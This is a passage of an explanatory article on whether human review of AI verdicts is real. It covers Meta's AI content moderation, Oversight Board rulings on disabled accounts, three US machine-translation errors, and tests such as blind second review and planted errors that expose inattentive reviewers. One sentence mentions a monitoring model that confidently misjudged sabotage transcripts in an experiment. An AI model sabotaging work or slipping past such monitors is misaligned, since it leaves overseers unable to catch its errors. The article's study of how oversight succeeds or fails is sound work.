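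Infobae notes that available accounts of the tests don't explain how Meta ran them, what counted as a mistake or which languages they included. It would matter, for example, whether the human reviewers had their normal tools and time limits. The tests also compared models with people, but a platform deciding how many reviewers to keep would learn more from a comparison that included people and models working together. Within days of the March announcement, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions independently, had asked for more openness. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They saw real potential in the change, partly because it could spare reviewers some of the worst material.

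The employees' accounts can't establish an error rate, because they come from a handful of anonymous people who chose to speak, and people who think the new system works well have less reason to contact a newspaper. But the accounts are good evidence about things insiders see directly, such as whether a team still exists or how hard it is to get a person to review a case. Meta's test results don't cover either.

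Complaint counts from outside groups have the same weakness as appeals. According to Infobae, the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 514 incidents of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Moderation might have got worse, or more people might have heard of the group. Infobae notes that these records don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. In the 296 cases where users said they had appealed, the group could document a reply in only 98, and nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies.

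The Financial Times reported that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions. If people handle only a tenth of reviews for some types of content, Meta will have far fewer new human decisions to train the models on new slang or test whether they interpret it correctly. Meta says it will monitor every model continuously, but it hasn't said how many posts people will judge independently for this purpose.

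### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

In June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision about a permanently disabled account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account, but criticised how the company reached that decision.

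Meta looked at the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, it removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the two threats online. It found them on a second review. Human review therefore didn't ensure that anyone looked at the most dangerous part of the case, although it is unclear from the decision how much of the account the first review covered.

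The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation when they had posted nothing of the kind, and some said that it rejected their appeals within moments. The Board rightly treats these reports as anecdotal, since it couldn't check them and people with a grievance are more likely to write in.

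The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it set out principles for the whole industry. It argued that an appeal against a disabled account isn't effective if the platform just puts the same information through the same automated process again. Users should be able to give written reasons, and platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases. This matters most for bans after a single violation, where one automated error can lead to someone losing an account.

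That demand is weaker than it may seem, because it requires human review only in borderline cases, and software would probably decide which cases those are. A model that is confidently wrong, like the one that misjudged the sabotage transcripts in the cross-task experiment, would not send its worst errors to a person.

Meta's stated policy goes further and has people make the final decision on all appeals against disabled accounts. Commenters' reports of instant rejections seem to conflict with this. Automated checks might turn away some appeals before a person sees them, or the rejections might predate the policy. An outside body could find out by examining a sample, but Appeals Centre Europe almost never received the content in disputes over account suspensions.

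### Translations that nobody checked

In translation, the missing reviewer usually comes to light only when someone suffers for it. Three American cases show how.

The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on an Afghan woman whose asylum claim a US court had refused. The court saw a contradiction between her interviews, in which she said she went through an event alone, and her written statement, which seemed to mention other people. A translator who later reviewed the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement.

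In 2017 a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, and used Google Translate to ask to search his car. The app's Spanish translation meant something closer to "Can I look for the car?" The trooper then found a large quantity of drugs. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge ruled that the driver hadn't validly consented and excluded the evidence. The patrol car's camera had recorded the exchange, so interpreters could compare what the trooper typed with what the driver read.

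In January 2021, Virginia's health department was relying on Google Translate for the Spanish version of its website. The tool turned a statement that the Covid-19 vaccine would not be mandatory into one that it wasn't necessary. Spanish speakers and the local press made the mistake public.

Each of these translations was a fluent sentence with a plausible meaning, so only someone who compared it with the original could see the fault. Translating the text back into English might have revealed the problem in the vaccine page and the asylum statement. It might not have helped the trooper, because the Spanish verb *buscar* can be translated back as "search".

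Three cases can't show how often this happens. They became known because a lawyer, a volunteer or a reader happened to compare two versions, and both still existed. If an asylum seeker's statement lost a detail in translation and they never met a second translator, the records would show them as someone with an inconsistent story.

### Telling whether review is real

A rule that requires human review doesn't ensure that the reviewer checks the tool's verdicts. The override rate, the share of verdicts that the reviewer changes, is the simplest sign of attention and is easy to collect, but it is nearly useless on its own.

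Suppose three reviewers each see 5,000 suggested verdicts and override 100 of them. The table shows three ways this could happen and what two further checks would find. In a blind second review, another person judges 400 of the accepted items without seeing the tool's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. In a planted-error test, a manager slips 50 deliberately wrong verdicts into the queue.

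| | Excellent tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | Excellent tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts from the tool | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 90 | 60 | 2 |
| Right verdicts overridden | 10 | 40 | 98 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 10 | 440 | 98 |
| Errors expected in a blind review of 400 accepted items | 1 | 36 | 8 |
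| Planted errors expected to be caught, out of 50 | 45 | 6 | 1 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these reviewers apart. Blind second review quickly exposes the inattentive reviewer with the poor tool, since about one in eleven accepted verdicts is wrong. It is less effective at exposing the inattentive reviewer with the excellent tool, because eight errors in 400 might seem acceptable. But this reviewer lowers accuracy to 96%, from the 98% the tool would achieve alone.

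Planted errors distinguish the careful reviewer from the other two because they test the reviewer however good the tool is. They need to resemble the tool's real mistakes and be rare enough that people don't start looking for them. Someone also has to remove them before a post is taken down or a translation goes to a client. A low score needs to be compared with how reviewers do without the tool's help. In the QE4PE experiment, translators who saw no highlights corrected only 44% of the planted critical errors, so a translator who catches half of them with a tool's help isn't necessarily relying on it too much.

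Time per decision is easier to measure and in extreme cases can show that no real review took place. A post-editor checking a 30-word sentence has to read about 60 words, including the source, which takes around 15 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. Someone who approves such sentences in three seconds each isn't comparing them with the source. A slow decision doesn't prove careful review, because the reviewer may be answering messages. Speed targets can also cause inattention, so a platform that finds three-second decisions should check how many decisions per hour it asked for.

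Careful people can disagree about the same case, which limits what blind second review can show and also makes platforms' error rates uncertain. It helps to measure how often two reviewers disagree when neither has seen a verdict, because only disagreement above that rate suggests that the tool or the first reviewer is at fault.

The last check is to withhold the tool's verdict on a random share of items. Suppose two reviewers each agree with 98% of the verdicts they see, but one matches 95% of the hidden verdicts and the other only 80%. Seeing the verdict is changing many more of the second reviewer's decisions, though the platform needs reference judgements to tell whether those changes are for the better. The platform should leave urgent threats out of the experiment, or have another person handle them with the flag showing, because hiding the flag on a real threat could do serious harm.
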